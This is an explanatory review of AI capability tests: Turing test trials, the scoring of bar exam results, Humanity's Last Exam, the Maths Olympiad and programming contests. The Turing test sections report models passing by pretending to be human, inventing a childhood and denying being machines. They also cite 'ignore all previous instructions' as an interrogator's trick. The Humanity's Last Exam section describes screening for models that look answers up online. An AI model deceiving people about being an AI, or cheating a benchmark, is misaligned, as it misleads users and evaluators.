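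The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI system as the human. It includes a later study with a 15-minute limit.

| AI system | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with persona | | | 59% |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | |
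| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both five-minute studies, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human 73% of the time and Llama with the persona 56% of the time. Without the persona, the rates fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for Llama. Interrogators chose ELIZA 23% of the time and GPT-4o 21%. The ELIZA result shows that the interrogators were paying some attention, though a few chose it because they did not expect an AI to be so rude.

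These results also show how low a bar Turing's forecast set. If interrogators are right 70% of the time, the machine has to fool them only 30% of the time, and GPT-4.5 did that even without the persona. ELIZA, which nobody thinks is intelligent, came within three points of 30% among the Prolific participants.

The 73% is also odd because a machine that nobody can tell from a person should win about half its games. GPT-4.5 did noticeably better, so it must have differed from the human witnesses in a way that the interrogators misread. An interrogator who knew this could have picked the witness who seemed less human each time and been right in 73% of games. Jones and Bergen reply that some people also come across as more human than others, and that the human witnesses might have matched the model if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old. Both points are fair, but the result still depends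 heavily on what the interrogators believed about AI.

### Longer conversations and other judges

Giving interrogators more than five minutes does not seem to help much if they spend the extra time on the same sort of chat. In a 15-minute study by Jones and Bergen, all 396 games ran for the full time, with a median of 22 messages per conversation, and interrogators still did no better than chance against GPT-5 or Llama. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that longer conversations give interrogators more evidence. It cites a very small trial by Restrepo Echavarría, in which people chatted on WhatsApp for about seven minutes and caught ChatGPT-4 in nine out of ten games.

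The longest of the recent trials took place in Finland in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to struggle, because Finnish is scarce in training data and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. They ran 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes each. In their final verdicts, judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three.

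Many judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. They gave this reason in 23 assessments, but only two of those were correct, because the model had usually written the slangy answer. Questions about the known limits of language models worked better.

The games tested respondents less thoroughly than their length suggests, because participants played judge and respondent at the same time and judges asked only about five questions each. Segersven and Henttonen also counted any result that did not differ significantly from chance as a pass, which is not a very demanding standard with only 36 games. Their data would just about fit a true accuracy of two-thirds for the judges' verdicts.

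The Finnish trial weakens one reservation about the San Diego results. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out how, since people had to write the persona for them. In Finland, the model wrote its own role, with short answers, small hesitations, occasional forgetfulness and light sarcasm. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which may have helped the model by removing a clue.

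Judges may do better when they know the person the machine is imitating. Wellyanto and colleagues used ten years of one author's private messages to build a system that imitated that author, then tested it on the author's friends and colleagues. In conversations of up to ten minutes, judges chose the real author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. They chose the system over a friend pretending to be the author in seven of ten rounds. Neither result differs reliably from chance. A machine can fail this version without lacking any general ability, since most people would also fail to convince a stranger that they were the stranger's old friend.

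Judges also seem to do better when they ask the questions themselves. The Russian news report *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей* (Antipov, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which people who read finished conversations recognised only 47% of the machine's replies as AI-written. In a small live version, judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and identified both correctly in all ten conversations. Stiff refusals, typing speed and message length helped give the model away. When the researchers used a Llama 3 model with its safety restrictions off, the judges were no longer always right. They had therefore been detecting, at least partly, a company's policy and some quirks of the software.

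*Human or Machine?* (February 2026) reports a trial in which speech was still harder to fake. The speech systems tested were mostly older ones, including one based on GPT-4o. Listeners judged the best of them human 38% of the time, compared with 87% for people speaking English and 70% for people speaking Chinese.

### Barnett's pass rule

None of these trials comes close to meeting the conditions in Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), which Barnett wrote. Besides the two hours of hostile conversation, it requires all judges and confederates (the human participants) to have an expert understanding of current AI systems and how they fail. The conversation may use pictures, sound or other media as long as it also allows ordinary language.

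The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the confederates. With five confederates, 20% is one person, so a judge counts in the AI's favour unless they rank it the least human of all six participants.

Barnett's test combines very demanding conditions with a lenient pass mark. If the AI were truly indistinguishable from the humans, each of the six participants would be equally likely to come last, so on average one judge in six would rank the AI last and five in six would count in its favour. The AI needs only half the judges in its favour, so it can pass even if the other half correctly pick it out as the impostor, which is three times the rate that guessing would produce.

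To pass, the AI only has to seem about as human as the less convincing confederates, which is roughly the 20th percentile of a group of AI experts trying to seem human. One argument for this leniency is that experts who know the typical mistakes of language models will probably find small differences in two hours, and a strict standard would make the date of AGI depend on removing the last of them.

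The leniency varies with the number of confederates. With a single confederate, 20% of one person rounds up to one, so at least half the judges must prefer the AI to that person. Jones and Bergen used this standard, and an indistinguishable AI would meet it only about half the time.

The number of judges matters too. Take an AI that 70% of expert judges would correctly rank last, and give it a panel of three. It needs two of them, and its chance of getting two or more is

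3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216.

That is about one in five. But the question resolves at the first success, so if five separate teams each ran such a trial, the chance of at least one pass would be about 70%. Metaculus can reject a badly designed test, and rejecting one with only three judges would be sensible.

### Samotsvety's stronger human opponent

In January 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety adapted a Metaculus question for its own definition of AGI. Under this definition, an AI has to pass an adversarial Turing test in which its human opponent is in the top 5% and can consult specialists in different subjects. The group explains "top 5%" as answering a range of general and specialised questions better than 95% of the population. At least half of the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least a third of the confederates.

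With *n* confederates, let *k* be the number whom the AI has to outrank, rounded up to a whole person. If nobody can distinguish the AI from the others, the expected share of judges in its favour is

(*n* + 1 − *k*) / (*n* + 1).

| Confederates | Barnett: AI must outrank | Expected share of judges | Samotsvety: AI must outrank | Expected share of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
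| 3 | 1 | 75% | 1 | 75% |
| 5 | 1 | 83% | 2 | 67% |
| 6 | 2 | 71% | 2 | 71% |
| 10 | 2 | 82% | 4 | 64% |

Moving from a fifth to a third makes a difference with five or ten confederates but not with three or six. The choice of human opponent is the larger change. Barnett's confederates are experts on AI and need not know much about law or chemistry. Samotsvety's can get help with almost any subject, so a judge can ask difficult questions about medicine or contract law and expect good answers from the humans, which would expose an AI that chats well but reasons badly.

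A knowledgeable opponent also makes the test easier for the AI in one respect. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were more often right when they judged a witness to be human because the witness didn't know something, since people expect an AI to know almost everything. A model in an ordinary Turing test therefore has to feign ignorance. If its human opponent can consult a chemist and a historian, broad knowledge is much weaker evidence of a machine, and the AI can show what it can do. This seems an improvement for a test of intelligence, although consulting an expert takes time and the organisers would have to hide the delay.

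### Does the test reward the wrong thing?

The main objection to all these versions is that they reward imitation. To win, a machine has to claim it had a childhood, make typing errors and deny being a machine. In the article from UC San Diego, Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models", and Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a human would. A developer that trains its models to be honest about being AI has reason not to enter them in such a test.

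*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) argues that it is unfair to Turing to complain that his test encourages fooling people. Gonçalves traces this complaint largely to Joseph Weizenbaum, the creator of ELIZA, whose reinterpretation of the test became influential. That history may be right, but it doesn't do much to defend modern versions of the test, whose rules do require the machine to pass as a person.

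The need to imitate humans makes a machine's failures hard to interpret. A system might prove theorems, run a company's accounts and learn a new game in an hour, and still lose because it uses certain words too often. In the study that Antipov describes, fairly simple classifiers beat human judges at most tasks by looking for patterns in words and sentence structure. Expert judges could learn some of those patterns. Samotsvety concedes that judges might still be able to unmask an AGI long after its abilities and economic value had become very high. Turing considered it a strong objection that machines might think very differently from humans, but answered that it need not trouble us if a machine could play the game well anyway. His answer supports relying on the test when a machine passes, but gives no reason to treat a failure as evidence of low ability.

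Defenders of the test reply that nobody can prepare for free questioning, an idea that arose long before computers. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes René Descartes, who called reason a "universal instrument". He thought a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for every situation, so building one that could cope with them all was practically impossible. The modern version of the argument is that a puzzle invented on the spot cannot be in a model's training data. The judge can also follow up on a weak answer, which is not possible in a written exam.

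This reply works only if the judges use their freedom, and most have not. In the five-minute games, Jones and Bergen found small talk in 61% and questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Training can prepare a model for small talk about hobbies and jobs, since the data is full of it. In a two-hour test, an expert could invent a card game, teach it to every participant, play a few rounds, and return an hour later to ask how a rule change would affect the best strategy. An AI that kept up with the humans would show that it can learn and remember something new.

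Free questioning also lets judges try to expose the machine without testing its intelligence. The most accurate interrogators in San Diego were those who typed something bizarre, such as random keystrokes, or tried a standard trick like telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. The rules of an adversarial test encourage such tactics by requiring judges to try to win. Andrew Ng's variant, in which the judge assigns tasks to be done on a computer, puts more weight on ability.

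A pass under Barnett's conditions would be strong evidence of general ability in conversation if the judges asked hard and varied questions and the organisers published the transcripts. A failure would be hard to interpret without knowing why the judges ranked the AI last. Samotsvety told its forecasters to read the definition "in spirit" to avoid such awkward cases, but judges who have to name the impostor cannot do the same.

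## Standardised exams

In a standardised exam, the candidate answers a fixed paper and a marker compares the answers with a key, so no judge has to decide whether the candidate is human. This appealed to people looking for a test of general intelligence. A university entrance exam also covers many topics in a few hours, and examiners keep the questions secret until the day so that candidates can't memorise the answers. Thousands of people sit the same paper, so anyone can convert a machine's score into a percentile.

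OpenAI emphasised such percentiles when it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. According to *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, at about the 89th percentile of test takers and well above the 75th that the older Metaculus question requires. It scored 710 on reading and writing, at about the 93rd percentile. The result that attracted most attention was its 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. OpenAI put that score at around the 90th percentile.

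### One bar exam score and four percentiles

Half the marks on the bar exam come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written work. GPT-4 scored 158 out of 200 on the first half and 140 on the second, for a total of 298. The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI didn't explain how it arrived at the percentile it reported. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that OpenAI's figure roughly matches a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile.

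February is an unusual month to choose, because most people who take the exam then have already failed it in July. Of the 710 people who took it in Illinois in February 2021, 426 were repeating it. On the Illinois charts, the median score is about 264 in February and 282 in July, so GPT-4 scored about 34 points above the February median and 16 above the July median. Martínez recalculated the percentile for July candidates, for first-time candidates, and for those who passed.

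| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

About 23% of July candidates nationally are also repeating the exam, and they score 16 points lower than first-timers on the multiple-choice half. Leaving them out lowers GPT-4 from the 68th percentile to the 62nd. No official score distribution exists for first-timers, so Martínez assumed a normal curve with a mean of 287.6 and estimated its spread from New York's pass rate.

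Leaving out the people who failed makes a bigger difference, because GPT-4 had beaten every one of them. The usual pass mark is 270. On Martínez's curve, 31% of first-timers score below 270 and 62% score below 298, so GPT-4's percentile among those who passed is

(0.62 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) = 0.45, or the 45th.

The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, but its table matches this arithmetic. The essay figure, the 15th percentile, is rougher and probably a little too low, because Martínez counted everyone with an essay score below 135 as having failed. A candidate with weak essays can still pass with a good multiple-choice score.

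In Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez recommends comparing GPT-4 with first-time candidates, or with those who passed if the percentile is meant to compare it with actual lawyers. That seems right for a claim about lawyers, but even the weakest group in the table is almost entirely people with legal training. Hardly anyone else could pass the exam, so GPT-4's score of 298 would probably be above the 99th percentile among all adults.

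The score itself is also uncertain, mainly because of the essays. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half and got 75.6% accuracy, against the original 75.7%, but the essay marks are harder to defend. Katz and colleagues, who ran the simulated exam, were lawyers without reported training in bar exam marking. They compared GPT-4's essays with good answers published by Maryland instead of using the official marking guidelines, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. Independent lawyers who marked blinded samples gave the same scores or higher ones, though they don't seem to have had the guidelines either. If the essay score was nine points too high, GPT-4 would fall to the 24th percentile of first-time takers on that half, but it would still have passed the exam comfortably.

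The prompt made a large difference to GPT-4's score. When Martínez simply told it to answer each question, it got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right, which is the 64th percentile among first-time test-takers. With a carefully written prompt that included worked examples, it got 79.5%, which is the 87th percentile. A human candidate's result doesn't usually depend on how somebody else phrases the instructions, and published percentiles don't adjust for this.

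### Questions the model may have seen

Once people have sat an exam, its questions are no longer secret and can end up in a model's training data. To check for this with GPT-4, OpenAI took three random 50-character strings from each question and searched the training data for them. It then estimated GPT-4's score from the questions that had no match.

| Exam | Share of questions found in training data | Full score | Score from the other questions |
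|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 0% | 298 (90th percentile) | 298 (90th) |
| SAT mathematics | 7% | 700 (89th) | 690 (89th) |
| SAT reading and writing | 12% | 710 (93rd) | 710 (93rd) |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 39% | 161 (83rd) | 167 (95th) |
| GRE Writing (graduate admission) | 100% | 4 out of 6 (54th) | None |

When OpenAI removed the exam questions that matched GPT-4's training data, most scores hardly changed, and the LSAT score went up. Scores should have dropped if GPT-4 had relied heavily on memorised answers, so this is decent evidence against wholesale copying, but the remaining LSAT questions may have been easier. A search for exact strings also misses paraphrased or translated questions. Outsiders can't repeat the search because they don't have the training data. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) makes this complaint about the claim that the bar exam was free of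 contamination.

A newly written exam solves only part of the problem. Martínez points out that people take the bar exam without books, whereas GPT-4 absorbed so much text in training that it effectively takes the exam "open-book". A closed-book exam tests people reasonably well partly because remembering that much law is difficult and usually requires understanding it, but a language model can store the rules much more easily.

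### What a score predicts

Employers and universities value exam scores for what they predict, such as whether a student will cope with a degree. Scores can predict such things because abilities tend to go together in people. Someone who can answer 200 questions on contracts and evidence has usually spent years reading cases and writing arguments, so a good score is a sign of skills that the exam doesn't test. This kind of inference makes a three-hour exam look like a test of general intelligence.

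*Position* (2025), a paper that urges researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests, denies that the inference carries over to machines. Test designers calibrate their questions and scoring on a defined human population, and outside it the scores may not mean the same thing. The technical requirement is called measurement invariance. It holds if

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability),

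which means that two candidates of equal ability have the same chance of each score whichever group they belong to. Suppose a person and a model are equally good at legal reasoning but the model has memorised far more law. The model will score higher, and anyone who uses the human scale will overestimate its reasoning. *Position* goes as far as calling it an "ontological error" to treat AI scores on human tests as strong evidence of human-like traits.

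GPT-4's bar exam result gives this view limited support. It scored at the 79th percentile of first-time takers on multiple choice and the 42nd on essays. If people's scores on the two halves have a correlation of 0.7, a person at the 79th percentile on multiple choice would be expected to reach about the 71st on essays. Roughly one such person in seven would still do as badly as GPT-4 or worse, so the gap is unusual but quite possible for a human candidate.

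GPT-4's uneven gains over its predecessor, GPT-3.5, are stranger. Martínez notes that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 scored 80 percentile points higher on the bar exam, 40 higher on the LSAT and 36 higher on the verbal part of the GRE, but no higher on GRE Writing. A student whose legal essays had improved that much would normally write better essays on other subjects too. Part of the bar exam gain may come from the February chart and the lenient marking, but even against first-time test-takers, GPT-4 placed in the 62nd percentile, up from the 2nd for GPT-3.5.

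Exams can be poor predictors for people too. Martínez points out that the bar exam covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and that practising lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions. Candidates also gain almost nothing by scoring far above the pass mark, so a high percentile is less informative than on the LSAT, where a better score can get someone into a better law school. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) concludes that passing a professional exam does not generally imply that an AI system has the abilities of a person who passes it.

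That conclusion is more convincing than a complete ban on human tests. A high bar exam score does show that a model can answer bar exam questions, which is worth knowing. Researchers can find out whether exam scores predict other abilities across AI models by measuring both. But until they establish that connection, they have to test the other abilities directly, and much of an exam's appeal was that it seemed to make this unnecessary. Tests that psychologists designed to measure separate mental abilities raise the same question of invariance.

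### From MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

AI researchers also wrote their own exams. The best known was MMLU, the multiple-choice test in 57 subjects that Barnett used in his Metaculus question. It was hard when it appeared in 2020, but leading models now score above 90%, and their remaining errors may be due as much to faulty questions as to the models' limitations. The testing company Artificial Analysis no longer relies on tests of this kind to rank the best models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index of nine tests, mostly of professional, coding and scientific tasks. A multilingual test derived from MMLU remains in use outside the index.

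One of the nine uses 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the intended successor to MMLU. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe how they built HLE in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for questions with short, checkable answers that a quick web search would not find. Contributors tried each question on several leading models, and it went forward only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions, which expert reviewers cut to a public set of 2,500, about 41% of them in mathematics. One question asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone supports in a hummingbird, and another asks for the closed syllables in a verse of the Hebrew Psalms.

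This selection makes early scores hard to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and its o1 model 8.0%, but these scores were bound to be low because the organisers had removed the questions that such models could answer. An equally capable model with different weaknesses would probably have done better. Later models' scores are more informative because contributors did not choose the questions to defeat those models.

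Progress since then has been fast. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think held the record in February 2026, with 48.4%. By late November, the highest score on the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, was 54.8%. Developers have reported higher scores from their own tests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and other tools, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of notes on Anthropic's model card.

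Web search lets a model cheat in a new way, by looking up a page that discusses the exam. Anthropic blocked known pages and had another model read every transcript for signs that Mythos had found an answer on such a page. Confirmed cases were marked wrong. HLE also has a private set of questions of similar difficulty, held back to detect memorisation in training. A much higher score on the public questions than on the private ones would indicate memorisation. This is a good method, but Scale Labs does not publish the private results, so readers can't make the comparison.

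Refusals also affect scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 set a record of 53% in Artificial Analysis' tests, although it refused 9% of the questions because of its safeguards. If the refusals counted as wrong answers, it correctly answered about 58% of the questions it attempted.

Mistakes in the answer key also keep the highest achievable score below 100%, a limit that Scale Labs calls the "noise ceiling". In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a new version of a corrected edition. The new version also replaces some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. The swap keeps the exam useful for longer but uses up questions that were valuable because nobody had seen them.

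HLE has no human percentile. Experts score around 90% in their own fields, according to Live Science, but that is the combined standard of many specialists. A classicist who scored 90% in a field that makes up 2% of the exam, and nothing elsewhere, would total 1.8%. A model that scores 55% very probably beats every living person on the exam as a whole while losing to an expert in the field on most individual topics. The organisers say that a high score alone would not suggest artificial general intelligence, since the exam leaves out open-ended research and creative problem-solving.

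### Full marks at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad still has the advantages that made exams attractive. It sets six new problems every year, worth seven points each, and strong human candidates sit the same paper. In 2024 a Google system solved four of the problems, but it needed two to three days, whereas contestants get nine hours. In 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). Five human contestants got full marks that year.

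In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), announced perfect scores. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* reports that companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished, and had to submit their answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned any human help and that the Olympiad's organisers marked the work. These arrangements deal with contamination much better than searching the training data does.

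Of the 666 human contestants, seven had full marks and 659 scored lower. A perfect score is therefore at the

100 × 659/666 = 98.9th percentile

of Olympiad contestants. These are people under 20 whom their countries selected, usually after several rounds of competition, so the percentile among all teenagers would be far higher. If only seven in 100 million could do as well, it would be above 99.9999. Nobody can calculate the real figure, because countries may send only six contestants each and many talented teenagers never enter. The percentile among professional mathematicians is unknown as well, since the age limit keeps them out.

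When an AI system gets full marks, its percentile depends entirely on how many people also did. If the problems had been easier and 70 contestants had solved them all, the same two systems would have been at the 89th percentile, though no worse at mathematics. A score of 42 out of 42 also does not show how much harder the problems could have been before the systems failed. The investor Deedy Das gave the 2026 problems to four other AI models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that all four got full marks.

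## Programming contests

Programming contests share some strengths of the Mathematical Olympiad, since the problems are new each time and strong human candidates attempt the same ones. A computer does the marking. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) describe the usual format in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*. Contestants get five to ten problems and about three hours. For each problem they write a program and send it to a server, which runs it on a large set of hidden tests. The program must give the right output on every test within limits on time and memory. Contestants learn whether it passed, though not necessarily why it failed, and incur penalties for wrong submissions.

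In Backspace, a problem of medium difficulty, a person types a string one letter at a time but may press Backspace instead of any letter, which deletes the last letter still on the screen. The program must determine whether this can produce a given second string. For example, "ababa" can become "ba" but not "bb". Trying every combination of key presses works for five letters, but a string can have 100,000, and the program must finish within two seconds and use no more than 256 megabytes of memory.

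The fast method compares the two strings starting from their last letters. If the letters match, the program moves back one letter in both strings. If they differ, it skips two letters of the first string, because pressing Backspace instead of typing a letter also deletes the letter before it. The program then compares again and never has to go back over a letter.

Researchers saw contests as a test of reasoning because contestants have to work out a method from the description of a problem. Contest organisers assume that people remember or look up old problems, so they write new ones that past solutions should not be enough to solve. Hidden tests also catch programs that copy a familiar method that nearly fits. Memorised techniques still help a good deal with new problems, though. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) note in *LiveCodeBench Pro* that some problems become much easier for a contestant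 who has the right piece of standard code ready.

### APPS and the 90% threshold

Live contests are awkward for everyday research, so researchers also collect old problems into benchmarks. Barnett's question uses one called APPS, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021). APPS has 10,000 problems from public coding websites, half for training and half for testing.

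| Level | Test problems | What the problems are like |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 1,000 | Most programmers with one or two years' experience can solve them, e.g. counting the vowels in a string |
| Interview | 3,000 | Harder problems of the kind employers set in technical interviews, often about trees or graphs |
| Competition | 1,000 | Problems from the most advanced school and university contests |

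Top-1 strict accuracy, the score in Barnett's question, allows one program per problem and counts only programs that pass every test. Problems have about 21 tests on average.

Barnett's threshold of 90% on the interview level therefore requires 2,700 correct programs out of 3,000. In 2021, the best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested solved about 21, and GPT-3 solved one. Programs also had to run quickly, and according to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its Codex model, Codex often found a correct solution that was too slow to pass. The highest interview-level score listed in *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) is 55%, which GPT-4 had reached by 2023 with a method called CodeChain.

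Today's leading models would very probably pass 90% on APPS, judging by their results on much harder problems, but their developers seem to have stopped reporting APPS scores. Researchers still use the benchmark. *ARIADNE* (2026), for example, evaluates a method on APPS and on newer collections with better tests or fresher problems. A pass would mean less now than in 2021, because the problems come from public websites where solutions circulate. Barnett's question does not limit APPS problems in the training data, whereas the older Metaculus question limits SAT exams.

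APPS also accepts some wrong programs. Li and colleagues examined 50 APPS problems that one of their models had apparently solved and found that 60% of the programs were wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues had reported a false positive rate below 1%, even for problems with only two tests. The two figures are compatible because they use different denominators. In the earlier check, a model passed 12 of the two-test problems, and eight of those passes (67%) were false. Hendrycks and colleagues divided the eight by all 886 two-test problems that the model had not really solved, which gives 0.9%. Weak tests inflate scores most when a poor model gets many attempts, and much less when a strong model submits one program. The model that Li and colleagues checked had written 10,000 programs per problem.

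### Ratings and percentiles

Contest websites give each contestant a rating. Codeforces, probably the best-known site, uses a system similar to the Elo ratings in chess. If contestant A has the rating *Ra* and contestant B has *Rb*, the chance that A finishes above B is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*Rb* − *Ra*)/400)).

Suppose A has 1,900 points and B has 1,500. The exponent is −400/400 = −1, so *E* = 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91, and A should finish above B in about ten contests out of eleven. The chance depends only on the difference between the ratings, so it is the same for 2,900 and 2,500. To rate an AI system, researchers can enter it in real or simulated contests and find the rating that best fits its placings against people with known ratings.

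The percentile of a contest rating depends on whose ratings it is compared with. Li and colleagues estimated that AlphaCode, a system from DeepMind, had a Codeforces rating of 1,238, higher than 72% of people who had entered a contest in the previous six months. But in the ten contests they simulated, AlphaCode's average placing was in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle. They suggest that strong contestants enter more often, so the people in a typical contest are better than the whole group who entered during those six months.

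Both figures compare AlphaCode only with people who enter programming contests, whom Li and colleagues call "a self-selected subset of all programmers". Most adults cannot program, and many professional programmers never enter a contest, so AlphaCode's percentile would presumably have been higher among all adults or all professional programmers.

### From mid-table to first place

AlphaCode got its result in 2022 by generating many programs for each problem, sometimes a million. It discarded the roughly 99% that failed the examples in the problem statement, grouped the rest by behavior, and submitted at most ten. Its estimated placing in individual contests ranged from the top 21% to the top 74%.

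OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Its o1-ioi system was a version of o1 with extra training on programming and a hand-designed procedure for choosing which programs to submit. The later o3 model did not use that procedure and often checked its own work, for instance by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its output with that of the main solution.

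| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| AlphaCode | 1,238 | 72nd |
| o1-preview | 1,258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | 2,214 | 98th |
| o3 (early version) | 2,724 | 99.8th |

AlphaCode has a lower rating than o1-preview but a higher percentile. AlphaCode's percentile dates from 2022 and o1-preview's from about 2024, and the two groups of researchers may have counted different users. The discrepancy is larger near the bottom of the scale, where Zheng and colleagues put a rating of 804 at about the 29th percentile and OpenAI put 808 at the 11th. Ratings are therefore easier to compare than percentiles, although they also depend on how many attempts a system gets.

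OpenAI entered its o1-ioi model in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students with six problems worth 600 points in total. The model scored 213 points and placed at the 49th percentile. A year later, an OpenAI system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

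The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams. At its 2025 World Finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, the system got 11 problems right on its first submission and the hardest on its ninth. OpenAI also says the system was a group of general-purpose models, none of them trained specifically for the ICPC. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 solved 11 problems and that an experimental model was needed for the last.

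Since then, AI systems have beaten all the human contestants at several events. In December 2025 an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI came first in a four-hour contest on the AtCoder platform, ahead of 804 people. Aliyeva (2026), in *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament*, puts the cost at about $1,300, mostly for access to models from OpenAI and Google. Contestants had to find good approximate solutions to a planning problem that is impractical to solve exactly.

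In July 2026, OpenAI won both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, which twelve of the world's best competitive programmers attended. In the division for exact solutions, its system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the system solved two problems that no human did. In the other division, the organisers had chosen a problem meant to favour people. Przemysław Dębiak, who had beaten OpenAI's model there in 2025, guessed that humans would need at least a few more days to match the 2026 system's score.

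In August, a version of Nvidia's Nemotron model scored 535.4 on the IOI problems under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the human contestants. Ginsburg believes it is the first AI system to outscore the best human contestant on an IOI problem set (*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, 2026). The best human contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27 in a field of nearly 400 people (Global Times, *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics*, 2026).

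Contests against humans can no longer measure how good such systems are. If a system finishes first every time, a higher Elo rating always fits its record better than a lower one, so the formula sets no upper limit on its rating. Its percentile among contestants stays at 100 however much it improves.

### Which problems the models failed

Winning a contest would be better evidence of general reasoning if models were good at every kind of problem in it. Zheng and colleagues tested whether they were in 2025, using 584 problems collected while contests were in progress so that no solutions were online. Programming olympiad medallists labelled each problem by the kind of thinking it required.

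The models did well when a problem needed standard techniques or a long step-by-step derivation. They did much worse when it depended on an insight. In one such problem, two players take turns repainting coloured cells in a row. A contestant can compute the winner for short rows, notice that the results repeat every 34 cells, and then write a program of about twenty lines. Most models had ratings below 1,500 on several types of problem like this, including game theory. They also struggled with problems that have many special cases, and with interactive problems, where the program exchanges messages with the marking system. People's ratings varied less across problem types.

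The medallists also compared 125 failed submissions by OpenAI's o3-mini with 125 by people with similar ratings. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of its algorithms than the people did, but 25 fewer in turning algorithms into code. It also failed the examples printed in the problems 45 more times, but it had no way to run its programs before submitting them.

The study's most quoted result is that no model solved any of the hardest problems, those with difficulty ratings above 3,000. This says less than it seems to. A contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals their own rating. The best model had a rating of 2,116, so its expected chance on a problem at 3,000 was

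1 / (1 + 10^((3,000 − 2,116)/400)) = 0.006.

A person with the same rating would be among the top 1.5% of contestants and would also have solved almost none of these problems. An early version of OpenAI's o3 had already solved three problems rated above 3,000 in simulated contests, though it had the advantages of running code and choosing among more than a thousand programs for each problem.

Models also seem to have become much better at noticing things since then. Dębiak describes AtCoder's problems that require exact solutions as very hard to think through but fairly easy to program, which makes them similar to those that models failed in 2025. OpenAI's system solved all five in 2026. It solved two of them only after hours of failed attempts, and its developers had never seen AtCoder problems as hard as those two.

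### Many attempts and heavy computation

If each attempt at a problem has an independent chance *p* of being right, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, ten attempts raise the chance to 40% and fifty raise it to 92%. Zheng and colleagues found that ten attempts raised the rating of OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium setting, from 1,793 to 2,334. In three of the five problem types that improved most, a contestant can often guess the answer without proving it, so some of the improvement probably came from lucky guesses.

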